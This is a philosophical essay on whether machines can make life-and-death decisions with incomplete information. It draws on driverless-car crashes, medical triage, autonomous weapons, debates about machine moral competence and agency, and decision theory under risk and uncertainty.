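# Whether machines can make life-and-death decisions on incomplete information

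## The question and one example

People sometimes have to make life-and-death decisions before they know the facts. Drivers do so on dark roads, soldiers at checkpoints, and doctors when more injured people arrive than the staff can treat at once. Machines now do some of this work. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about whether a machine could ever be fit to make such decisions, or only to carry out what people have decided for it. An invented case helps to separate the parts of the question.

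A driverless car is travelling at night when its sensors detect a shape in its lane. There is a 10% chance that the shape is a person; otherwise it is debris. If the car drives on and the shape is a person, it kills them. If it brakes hard, it stops short of the shape, but there is a 1% chance that the braking kills someone in the car behind. The car can also slow down and look again. This endangers nobody else, but if the shape is a person, there is a 30% chance that the car reacts too late to save them. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and do not describe a real vehicle.

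| What the shape is | Drive on | Brake hard | Slow and look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris (90%) | Nobody dies | 1% chance that someone behind dies | Nobody dies |
| A person (10%) | The person dies | The person lives; 1% chance that someone behind dies | The person lives in seven cases of ten and dies in three |

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a standard way of describing such cases. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) applies it to a car approaching a pedestrian who may or may not step into the road. The description starts with a set of possible worlds, exactly one of which is the actual world. An act is a function that assigns to each world the outcome of performing that act there. A utility function gives every outcome a number for its moral value. A credence function gives every set of worlds a number between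 0 and 1, which is the decider's degree of belief that the actual world is in that set. By this standard the table simplifies a little, because the car also does not know whether braking would kill someone behind it or whether a second look would come too late. A full list would have six worlds: debris, a person whom slowing would save, and a person whom slowing would not save, each with and without someone behind whom braking would kill.

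This description alone doesn't determine what the car should do. That also requires values for the outcomes and a rule for combining them with the probabilities, and people dispute both. The car's information is incomplete in the sense that it lacks facts that would change which act is right, not just irrelevant facts such as the colour of the debris.

The case deliberately differs from the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that long dominated writing on driverless cars. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The bystander knows exactly what each choice will cause. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls an argument he and Jilles Smids made in 2016 that real crashes involve risk and uncertainty, and raise questions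 of responsibility that readers of the thought experiments are meant to set aside. Keeling answers that the gap is smaller than it looks. A decider can use probabilities to weight each outcome, but somebody must first work out which features of an outcome matter, and trolley cases help with that. He seems right, though his point settles little in the case of the shape on the road, where every bad outcome is the death of one person. The difficulty there is mostly in the probabilities, though some of it may be in facts about responsibility that the example leaves open, such as whether the car behind was following too closely.

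### A night road in Arizona

A case similar to the invented one happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A test vehicle from the ride-hailing company Uber was driving itself at 45 mph when Elaine Herzberg began pushing her bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It treated an object of unknown type as static, and did not treat it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the vehicle's path.

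The software also delayed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's engineers added this delay to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Braking hard for a false alarm is also dangerous, which is why the invented example includes a figure for that danger. The vehicle hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the inattention of the human operator, who was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing risk among the contributing factors.

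### Three separate questions

What is the right thing to do when facts are missing? Suppose the shape is in fact a torn tarpaulin. Then braking saves nobody, and anyone who knew that would drive on. But nobody in or behind the car knows it. It seems odd to say that the answer depends on something no one could find out in time, but just as odd to say that the tarpaulin makes no difference.

Another question is what changes when the harm is final. If each death were instead a dented bumper and the probabilities stayed the same, most people would feel much freer to drive on, and if the choice went badly, someone could pay for the repair. No later action can undo a death. Perhaps this matters only because death is so much worse than a dent, in which case giving death a large enough negative value accounts for it. Or perhaps finality matters in itself and gives a reason to keep options open. The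 question is especially pressing when slowing down is possible, because a second look provides more information but leads to deaths.

A further question is whether a machine can be competent to make the decision. So far, saying that the car "decides" means only that its computations select one act over the others. A machine could select the right act every time and still lack moral competence, which is, roughly, the ability to act rightly because of the considerations that make the act right. Someone may think it obvious what the car should do but deny that any machine can be competent to decide it, or may find the example hard but think machines competent in principle. An argument about one of the three questions therefore needs more support before it applies to the others, and much public debate about driverless cars shifts between them without distinguishing them.

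### Risk and deep uncertainty

In the invented car example, the probability that the shape is a person is 10%. Engineers could have estimated this by collecting thousands of night-time shapes with similar sensor readings and counting how many turned out to be people. When a decider does not know the outcome but can estimate its probability, the situation is called risk. Under deep uncertainty, nobody can estimate the probabilities with confidence, or perhaps even list the possible outcomes. The economist Frank Knight drew this distinction in 1921.

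Some writers define the second term more strictly than others. The *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes the narrower case in which the possible outcomes are known but their probabilities are imprecise. An engineer might be able to say only that the chance of a person is between 1% and 40%. The IPCC recommends reporting the range itself so that decision-makers can apply their own views on precaution. With a range instead of a single number, measurement settles only part of the choice, and somebody has to decide how cautious the car should be.

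The wider problem of possibilities that nobody listed is worse, because they are assigned no probability at all. Uber's software came close to this. According to the NTSB, it assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still have used the pedestrian's speed to predict that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it did not.

The online essay *Risk and uncertainty* objects that these situations lie on a continuum, from having an extremely good basis for estimating a probability to having hardly any. The objection is reasonable, because even the well-supported 10% assumes that tonight's road resembles the roads where the engineers collected their data, and nobody can be certain of that. But a difference of degree can still be large enough to call for different conduct, as the difference between dusk and darkness does. The continuum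 is also hard to extend to outcomes that nobody has thought of. One can reserve a few per cent for "something else", but that figure is no help in deciding what the car should do about it.

### Before the outcome and after it

Suppose the car brakes, someone in the car behind dies, and the shape turns out to be a cardboard box. If we judge the decision ex post, after the outcome is known, braking led to a death and avoided only a box. If we judge it ex ante, by what the car's sensors and makers could know at the time, we weigh a 10% chance that a person was in the road against a 1% chance that braking would kill someone behind. Now suppose the car drives on and the shape is again a box. No one is hurt, but that would be true in nine such cases out of ten whether or not driving on was defensible, so a single outcome is poor evidence about the choice that led to it.

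The proper starting point for an ex ante view is not always clear. On 23 January 2026 a driverless taxi operated by Waymo struck a child near her school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports the company's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, whereas in Waymo's own peer-reviewed model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison takes the situation as given. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation that starts earlier and covers how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, including whether they keep to the speed limits. A car may do well on an ex ante judgement that starts when a child runs out,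 and badly on one that starts earlier, because it was already going too fast for a street full of children.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

An engineer might write the car's response by hand, so that it brakes if the probability of a person exceeds one threshold and slows down if the probability falls between that threshold and a lower one. The response to a shape with a 10% chance of being a person is then a line of code, which anyone with access can read, criticise and change. The Uber vehicle's one-second delay was a written rule of this kind. So was its definition of an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or for a sufficiently abrupt change in braking.

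A learned system has no such line. Engineers choose a network of simple computing units, show it many examples, and let an automatic procedure adjust the strengths of the connections until the outputs fit the examples well enough. Keeling contrasts "top-down" engineering, in which the car follows rules that logic can express, with "bottom-up" engineering, in which its actions come from a network without explicit rules. People usually have to test a learned system to find out what it does with a 10% shape, and a test on one shape is limited evidence about the next. Its makers have fixed the training and perhaps the finished network, but they have not foreseen each act, just as the makers of a chess program cannot foresee each move. Language models, which produce text from patterns in very large collections of writing, are learned systems in this sense.

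Many designs combine a learned component with written rules. The learned component may estimate a 10% probability that the shape is a person, and a rule may then determine what the car does at that probability. If such a car kills someone, the error may be in the estimate or the rule, and each needs a different fix.

### Why the human case looks different

A human driver who sees the shape has perhaps a second to react. She brakes, swerves or freezes, and other people judge her afterwards, usually making some allowance for fright and for what she could see. They don't assume she had planned her response. The people who decide how a driverless car will respond have months to think about it, and they decide before anyone knows who will be on the road. Because of this difference, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a German government panel, doubted that programmers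 could turn after-the-fact judgements about drivers into general rules.

It seems to follow that the car's makers cannot use panic as an excuse, and that they choose for a whole fleet, so a threshold slightly too high or too low applies on every road where the cars drive. The same fact can also count in the machine's favour. Krügel, a researcher at the Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt in Germany, suggests that connected automated vehicles may make it possible to manage traffic risk more deliberately than with impulsive human drivers.

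The contrast is less sharp in practice. Human drivers also settle a good deal beforehand through their habits of speed and following distance, and soldiers and nurses train so that they will not have to think everything out on the spot. A machine's conduct, in turn, is not wholly settled in advance. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Nobody was hurt. The car had in effect taken the third option in the invented example, slowing down to find out more, and the mistake that mattered was the wrong answer a person gave in the moment.

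A company can also update a whole fleet of machines overnight after an incident, but someone still has to find out whether the update was the right one. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct how they responded to school buses, yet the Austin school district told Blad that the violations continued. In November 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that the regulator was looking into whether the correction had worked.

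### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence on how people and machines handle such choices comes mainly from driving, war and medical triage, which means sorting patients by urgency when not everyone can be treated at once. The missing fact differs between these fields. On the road, it is often what an object is or where it will move next. In war, it is whether a potential target is a fighter or a civilian. In triage, it is how ill a patient is before the test results arrive. The fields also differ in what people learn afterwards. A driverless car's cameras will usually show within seconds whether a shape was a person. A patient whom a nurse sends to wait can be moved back to the front of the queue if he gets worse and someone notices. After an air strike, people may never find out who the dead were.

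## What moral competence is, and the arguments that machines cannot have it

If nobody ever finds out who was in a bombed building, people cannot judge the decision to bomb it by the results. They have to judge the decider by how it decides, and look for moral competence. This is the capacity to produce morally appropriate outputs because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Moral performance requires only that the outputs be appropriate, for whatever reason. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, set out the distinction in the journal *Nature* in 2026 with researchers from Google DeepMind and other universities. He told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, that it is possible to perform well without understanding.

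Imagine two driverless cars that both brake for the shape on the night road. One brakes because its software puts the chance of a person at 10% and gives a death great weight. The other brakes because the lane markings there are worn, and on the roads where it was trained, people mostly crossed at worn markings. Both cars perform equally well tonight, but on a freshly painted road the second would drive on. Competence therefore matters in practice as evidence of how a system will behave in untested situations. May and his co-authors think it is likely to be the best evidence of reliable moral performance at scale.

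Whether the car that responds to the 10% is morally competent depends on how strictly the term is defined. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a weaker sense, the capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations and produce judgements that suit the context. In a stronger sense, only agents capable of evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others are morally competent, and current language models are not. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Read literally, that might include the car that relies on worn markings, as long as the road isn't repainted. The paper's tests are more demanding and, according to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), score how well a system identifies, weighs and combines the morally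 relevant features of a case, with an ethicist's work as the baseline.

Cognitive scientists, following the linguist Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A triage nurse who sorts a patient wrongly at the end of a double shift may be as competent as ever. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models, which may fail a test only because they cannot answer in the right format, even though the probabilities they assign to the possible answers show that they have the capacity. Passing one test doesn't prove competence either. Moral competence also requires that the capacity respond to the right considerations.

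### Agency and responsibility

Moral competence is a capacity, whereas moral agency is a status. If Tommy destroys Marvin's house, it matters whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025), the Oxford doctoral thesis that gives this example, distinguishes two kinds of moral agent. A deontic moral agent's actions can be morally wrong. Others can also properly hold a responsible moral agent responsible. A small child who hits her brother roughly illustrates the difference, since she may do something wrong without being fully to blame.

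Being an agent takes much less than being a moral agent. The philosopher Misselhorn counts a chess program as an agent, though not a moral one, because it processes information about the game and makes decisions with the aim of winning.

Semler holds that moral agency requires both moral competence and the capacity to act intentionally. Responsibility raises further questions. A competent driver who kills someone through carelessness is responsible partly because she could have done better. If a machine weighed all the considerations well, it might still be odd to blame it, because people designed the dispositions behind its choice.

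### What a competent machine would have to do

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz considers how engineers might try to repair a robot that lacks moral competence. The robot has a rule that makes it act wrongly in a certain situation, so its engineers add a list of forbidden actions. The robot might then do nothing, which can be just as bad, so they have it choose the best action that is not on the list. But sometimes every option is on the list, including doing nothing. They could let the robot take whichever option has the highest utility, but practical considerations might then outweigh moral ones. For example, a robot might call for help instead of carrying a badly wounded person to hospital, because carrying uses too much energy.

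Scheutz thinks that even if the engineers found a way to include moral values in the utilities, the robot would run into trouble when information is missing. It may lack information about how badly each person would be hurt. Finding out more can also endanger someone. For example, a robotic vehicle carrying wounded soldiers might detour into enemy territory to see how strong the enemy is before attempting another rescue. The car that slows down to look again at the shape poses a smaller version of this problem. The robot may also have no time for the calculation.

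Scheutz, a roboticist, ends with a list of open questions, which imply that a competent robot would have to detect when a situation is morally charged, recognise when an action is impermissible, choose the best option when every option is impermissible, and reach a sound decision within a time limit. He concedes that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of, but thinks engineers should start work without waiting for psychologists and philosophers to agree.

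Lazar, a philosopher and one of Kilov's co-authors, offers a different division in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*. He defines normative competence as the ability to recognise, understand and act on reasons, and treats moral competence as its most important part. The analytical side is recognising and understanding reasons, and so knowing which actions they support. The practical side is being disposed to take those actions. Someone may be very good at working out what is right but not inclined to do it, and Lazar remarks that people who want to behave better don't usually think a PhD in moral philosophy is the most direct route. Someone may also reliably do the right thing but be poor at explaining why.

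His own group has mostly studied the analytical side, but cars and weapons kill people through what they do. A language model's excellent essay on why a car should brake for the shape is limited evidence that a car controlled by the same model would brake.

### The facsimile problem

Language models learn from text that includes many published moral puzzles and commentary on them. When a model gives a good answer, it may be reasoning about the case or reproducing a pattern from that text, and one cannot tell which from the answer alone. May and his co-authors call this the facsimile problem.

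Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* gives the example of a father who donates sperm so that his son can have a child, which looks like incest on the surface but has different ethical implications. *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Moore and Gottlieb, contrasts two versions in which an infertile man's father agrees to help. In one, the father insists on having sex with the son's wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, everyone involved consents and nobody hides anything. A model that has only learned to associate such family arrangements with condemnation may condemn both. A model that responds to the deception and the pressure on the wife would condemn the first much more strongly than the second.

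A correct answer to this pair is some evidence of competence, but that evidence will weaken because news sites have reported the sperm-donation example, and developers may well train later models on text that discusses it. May's group therefore wants testers to write new cases and vary them systematically. Some changes should affect the verdict. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when planning a surprise party. Moving the lie from a Monday to a Tuesday should make no difference. In the night-road case, a competent system should respond differently if the chance of a person falls from 10% to one in a million, but not if the debris changes colour. Testers also need to vary the format because, according to UAB Reporter, researchers have found models giving opposite answers to identical questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing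 from a list.

Lazar looks for coherence, meaning that a system's judgements about different cases make sense together. Current models can easily produce a justification for any side of a single problem. He argues that if a model's judgements also fit together across many cases, there is more reason to believe that its justifications reflect what drives its behaviour.

Humans also learn morality partly by repeating what they hear. On Moore and Gottlieb's slides, a student asks whether anyone could prove moral competence in humans by the standard researchers apply to language models. Perhaps nobody could, though people usually have much more evidence about each other than a set of written answers. The facsimile problem makes moral competence hard to establish in machines, but does not show that they lack it. May does not believe that current AI systems have it, but thinks future ones might.

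### Codes and judgement

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human making the decision. In one, they argue that machines can only follow rules and that nobody can fully capture moral judgement in a set of rules. They conclude that a machine cannot exercise moral judgement, so it will sometimes decide wrongly where a person with good judgement would not.

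The premise about rules owes much to the philosopher John McDowell. A kind and sensible person might try to write down everything that kindness requires, with every exception she can think of. McDowell argues that she will eventually meet a case where following her own code strikes her as wrong, because her understanding of kindness was never a list of rules. Scheutz describes a care robot that must consult a remote supervisor before giving its patient any medication. The patient is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller that would do no harm, but the connection is down. A human carer might break the rule and explain later. An engineer could add an exception for lost connections, but would then have to consider patients who cut the connection to get the drug.

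Purves and colleagues show that many philosophers accept a modest form of this premise, even among those who favour general principles. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that any rule of conduct will need exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks that right and wrong depend on rules with good consequences, agrees that applying the rules takes sensitivity and judgement. Groff and Symons (2023) make the related argument that Aristotle's idea of full moral virtue does not lend itself to a straightforwardly algorithmic treatment.

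The premise about machines is weaker. It fits the Uber vehicle in Tempe, whose software had no explicit goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. But engineers who train a network do not write a moral code for it to apply. A defender of the argument can rightly reply that a trained network is still a program and that every step of its computation follows a rule. But those are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, while McDowell's point concerns rules that a person could state and apply, such as "never deceive a patient". His point gives no reason to think that a process built from simple rules cannot produce good judgement. If it did, human judgement would also be in doubt, since nerve cells presumably follow physical laws. "Rule" seems to mean a moral principle in one premise and any step of a computation in the other.

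Lazar agrees that nobody can write down rules for every situation a capable AI system will meet, but he concludes that the system therefore needs moral competence of its own, because any set of instructions will be incomplete and need interpretation. He mostly considered machine ethics a waste of time until about 2022, when language models that could follow instructions and discuss moral cases changed his mind. He still calls the idea of translating Kant's categorical imperative into a programming language ludicrous.

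Part of the worry about moral codes still applies to learned systems. They train on a finite set of examples, and Lazar regards situations unlike those examples as the great weakness of machine learning. When a system decides wrongly in such a situation, someone may die. Testing is needed to find out how often this happens, because it cannot be inferred from the fact that nobody can codify morality.

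### Killing for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues' other objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who decides to kill should do so for the reasons that justify the killing.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. A machine that kills therefore never does so for the right reasons, which counts against letting it decide, even when the killing is justified.

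The claim about reasons is supported mainly by cases about soldiers. One soldier is a racist who wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but he fights in a just war and attacks only legitimate targets. Another is a sociopath who is indifferent to moral reasons but also follows the rules. Many people would be uneasy about an army that knowingly sent either man to kill. Purves and colleagues compare autonomous weapons to the sociopath. They accept that a few sociopaths will always get into the military, but think it is much worse to adopt a policy of deploying large numbers of them.

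If a racist soldier shoots an enemy fighter who is about to fire on civilians, the civilians are as safe as they would have been with a decent soldier, and the fighter has no more reason to complain than if a decent soldier had shot him. The soldier's racism is plainly a moral fault, but it is less clear that it makes the shot wrong.

Some of the unease about the racist soldier may come from what we expect him to do next. If he sees a figure in poor light carrying something long, which could be a rifle or a spade, his wish to kill will make him quick to see a rifle. When information is incomplete, bad motives easily lead to bad decisions. A machine has no hatred to distort its estimate, although biased training data might. To isolate the point about reasons, we have to imagine that the racist soldier handles every doubtful case exactly as a decent soldier would. Much of the unease then goes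 away. The remaining unease supports the argument but seems too weak to show that the killing itself is wrong.

The claim that machines have no attitudes is also disputed. In earlier work on military robots, the philosopher Robert Sparrow assumed that AI systems would have beliefs, desires and values in at least a loose sense, and Purves and colleagues explicitly disagree with him. Semler considers two theories of mental states. On the interpretivist view, roughly, something has beliefs if treating it as a believer makes good sense of its behaviour. On the representationalist view, it needs internal states that represent the world in the right way. Semler concludes that existing AI systems have no mental states on either view, but that nothing in principle prevents AI systems from being moral agents. The claim may therefore be true only of today's machines.

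Alternatively, the right reasons could belong to the people who use the machine. When a commander orders a missile strike, we ask about her reasons. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is different because it chooses whom to kill. They accept an awkward consequence of this view, which is that a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians would face a serious moral objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because it would choose its victims. They add that it could still be an improvement, since ordinary mines kill civilians indiscriminately. In their view, the objection to autonomous weapons always has some force, but other considerations can outweigh it, for example if the weapons made significantly fewer mistakes than soldiers.

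Semler similarly argues that delegating moral decisions of any kind to AI systems is wrong, even if the outputs are reliable and accurate, because it replaces moral actions with mere behaviour. On both arguments, something is missing even when the machine decides correctly, so neither depends on it shooting the wrong person or failing to brake for a pedestrian. Anyone who wants to keep machines out of such decisions for this reason has to say how many deaths from human error they would accept.

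### Noticing what matters

Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally. People cannot weigh a consideration they have not noticed. Scheutz gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that starts moving while a cat is sitting on it. The frightened cat jumps off and sprains its ankle, and the robot cannot detect the harm it has done or learn from it.

The argument against machines starts with the feelings through which people often notice morally important things, such as a jolt of alarm when a child runs towards the kerb, or unease about a patient who has gone quiet. On this argument, such feelings depend on a living body, so machines, which have no such body, will overlook things that people would notice. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency*, a conference abstract that cites Graff's 2024 paper on moral sensitivity, discusses the role of metabolism,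 hormones, feelings and interoception (the sense of the body's internal state), and how plausible it is to emulate these processes artificially.

If this argument is sound, machines would decide wrongly, at least when the feature they miss would change what is right to do. The argument is especially important when information is incomplete, because moral sensitivity includes noticing what one doesn't know. An officer about to order a strike on a workshop may ask whether a family lives upstairs. A targeting system that cannot represent this possibility will in effect treat the upper floor as empty, even though no one has estimated the chance that it is.

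But the argument works only if feelings are the only way to notice what is morally relevant, and the human way may be just one of several. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term "anthropocentric bias" for, among other things, dismissing a capacity because a machine does not achieve it in a recognisably human way. Lazar reports that language models, which have no bodies, did better than people, including philosophers, at picking out the morally relevant features of short written cases. He wonders whether such results are a counterexample to sentimentalism, the view that moral judgement rests on emotion, or whether the models contain something that works like emotion.

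Lazar also recognizes how limited this evidence is. Someone who condenses a real situation into fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. A triage nurse has to notice which patient in a crowded waiting room is getting worse, without a written summary to guide her. Lazar's group has started to test models on first-person video, which contains far more irrelevant detail, but he makes no definitive claims about how well they do.

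How much sensitivity a machine needs depends on its job. Engineers know most of the relevant features of an ordinary road in advance, so a car that detects people reliably may need little more. Nobody could list beforehand every detail that might matter at a military checkpoint, such as a child's seat in the back of an approaching car, or a driver looking at a sign in a language he may not be able to read.

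### Having nothing at stake

Noticing that something matters differs from caring about it. Purves and colleagues assume that psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, but they note that the data also support the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts but are not moved by them. Even a machine with excellent moral sensitivity might be similarly unmoved, because it has nothing to lose.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a flawed understanding of ethics. Following the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he sees ethics as more personal than people who work on machine ethics usually recognise. One could extend this to life-and-death decisions by arguing that nobody can grasp the weight of a death unless it matters to them whether they decide rightly. On this argument, things can matter only to a being with feelings or interests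 of its own. Machines have neither, so they cannot grasp what is at stake, however well they calculate.

This fits how people respond to risk. A driver who hits a shape in the dark and finds it was a tarpaulin may still be shaking an hour later because it could have been a person. Her distress seems to be part of taking the risk seriously. A self-driving car can record the collision and assign a very large penalty to killing a person, but the penalty is only a number that changes which action it selects.

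Another version of the argument is about duties. Many philosophers hold that violating someone's right means breaching a duty to respect it. Machines have no duties in the usual sense, so it is hard to explain how a machine could violate the rights of the person it kills. The victim looks merely unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. In most cases, though, the people who built or deployed the machine had a duty not to endanger others, and they breached it. The problem remains when the machine acts so independently that nobody can trace the death to a breach by any person. Even then, the problem concerns what the victim's family can claim, and does not show that a machine would choose worse than a person.

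The philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, her argument is that a moral agent must be autonomous and morally responsible, and that algorithms can be neither because they cannot experience pleasure or pain. Semler, whose thesis Véliz co-supervised, disagrees. Semler imagines TJ, an alien who speaks English and interacts with people, but whose inner workings nobody understands. We might judge whether TJ is a moral agent by TJ's behaviour, and then learn that TJ's brain is made of gummy worms. Semler asks which capacities moral agency requires and whether TJ has them, whatever TJ is made of. Semler argues that a moral agent must be able to act intentionally and respond to moral reasons, and must have moral understanding, but that none of this requires consciousness. Semler does not think existing AI systems qualify,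 because they have no mental states and only minimal moral competence.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin sees a robot's lack of some feelings as an advantage, because it does not become frightened or angry. Suppose a soldier at a checkpoint sees a car approaching without slowing down. The driver may be a suicide bomber, or the brakes may have failed. The soldier would learn more by waiting, but waiting could kill him, and fear strongly pushes him to fire early. A robot could wait longer, because losing a robot is much less bad than losing a soldier. Scheutz makes a similar point about driverless cars, which do not have to consider their own destruction as a human driver does, although their passengers' lives still count.

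However, a machine that cannot feel fear presumably cannot feel compassion either. A soldier may hold his fire because he pities a terrified teenager whom the laws of war allow him to shoot. Scheutz suggests that empathy would affect whether a human carer gave the patient in pain his medication against orders. Whether people decide better with these feelings than a machine does without them is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a checkpoint and a hospital. Having no stake in the outcome would make machines decide wrongly only if caring about it made people more careful, or more merciful where mercy is right, in ways engineers could not reproduce. Otherwise, something is still missing when machines decide rightly, but its absence does not make their decisions wrong.

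What machines lack may matter more in some roles than in others. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, argues that even genuine artificial moral agents would differ from humans in moral status and in feeling if they were not conscious. These differences affect relationships and responsibility, and Semler thinks they are grounds for requiring humans to make certain decisions. When a hospital has one ventilator left and two patients who need it, the family of the patient who goes without may believe that a machine would have chosen just as well, and still want the decision to come from a doctor who can feel sorry about it.

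## What one ought to do when facts are missing

A doctor or machine assigning the last ventilator may not know which patient would recover with it. Suppose a doctor gives it to the patient with the better test results, but he dies that night of a blood clot that no test had detected. The other patient, who would have recovered on the ventilator, dies without it. The doctor seems to have done both the right thing and the wrong thing. Philosophers usually explain this by distinguishing several senses of "ought".

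What the doctor objectively ought to do depends on all the facts, whether or not anyone knows them, so she ought to have chosen the other patient. What she prospectively ought to do depends on the evidence she has, which favoured the patient she chose. What she subjectively ought to do depends on what she believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also calls these the fact-relative, evidence-relative and belief-relative senses. The subjective and prospective senses diverge when someone's beliefs go beyond their evidence. A doctor who is convinced that left-handed patients do better on ventilators subjectively ought to favour them, but her evidence gives her no reason to.

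Holly Smith, in *Subjective Rightness*, describes three security guards in a skyscraper after a plane has hit it. One of them, Tom, believes the lifts will fail, so he sends the office workers down the stairs. The stairs take too long and the workers die, although the lifts would have got them out. Another guard, Joan, also believes the lifts will fail, but she has a grudge against her ex-husband and sends everyone at his firm to the lifts, which save them. We could describe both guards without a special sense of "right" by saying that Tom acted wrongly but has an excuse, because he believed he was doing what was objectively right, while Joan acted rightly but deserves blame.

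Pete thinks there is an 80% chance that the lifts will fail and a 50% chance that the stairs will be too slow. He chooses the stairs and everyone dies, although the lifts would have worked. Pete doesn't have Tom's excuse, because he knew he was uncertain and never believed that the stairs were objectively right. Yet it was clearly appropriate to prefer a 50% chance of saving people to a 20% chance. Smith concludes that we need a sense of "right" for people who are uncertain, and not just for people who are mistaken. A car that estimates a 10% chance that a person is in its lane faces the same kind of uncertainty as Pete.

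The subjective sense of "ought" is hard to apply to machines because philosophers dispute whether machines have beliefs. The prospective sense is easier to apply because engineers can usually establish what data a machine had when it acted.

### The drug that is certainly not the best

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor, Jill, whose patient John has an annoying but not dangerous skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it completely. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, and Jill cannot find out which is which.

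Almost everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe drug A. The usual explanation is that she should maximise expected utility. For each act, one multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability that the act leads to it, and adds up the results:

EU(act) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O given the act) × U(O)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns a complete cure a utility of 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100. It treats Drug A's partial cure as certain, so Drug A has an expected utility of 90. Drugs B and C each have a 50% chance of a complete cure and a 50% chance of death, so each has an expected utility of 0.

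Jill therefore ought to prescribe drug A, the one drug she knows is not the best, even though drug B has a 50% chance of being objectively right. When facts are missing, what one ought to do depends on how bad a mistake would be, as well as on how likely each option is to be objectively right.

The utilities are only illustrative, and they have a strange implication. Suppose a fourth drug had a 95% chance of curing John completely and a 5% chance of killing him. Its expected utility would also be 90, so by these figures Jill should be indifferent between it and drug A. Few doctors would accept a 5% risk of death to clear up the rest of a rash. If death has a utility of −100,000 instead, the largest acceptable risk for the same improvement falls to about one in 10,000. Drug A is still the best of the original three, because making death worse only lowers the expected utility of drugs B and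 C. But a machine that used the original figures would choose correctly among those three and still badly misjudge the fourth by rating it as highly as drug A.

The philosophers Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discussed a similar case in 2010, which *The miners paradox* sets out in a table. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts as flood water rises, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the miners' shaft saves all ten, blocking the other drowns all ten, and blocking neither divides the water between the shafts and drowns only the miner who is lowest down. In Shaffer's version the two shafts are equally likely, so blocking either one leads to five deaths on average and blocking neither leads to one. The rescuers should block neither, even though they know they would act differently if they had all the facts. They should block a shaft only if they are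 more than 90% sure that the miners are in it.

This is a paradox because the following argument looks valid. If the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block shaft A. If the miners are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block shaft B. The miners are in one or the other, so the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. One explanation is that "ought" is objective in the premises, whereas the rescuers need to know what they prospectively ought to do. Philosophers of language have offered many other explanations, and Schwarz complains in *Should you rescue the miners?* that many of these wrongly imply that one ought to rescue all ten.

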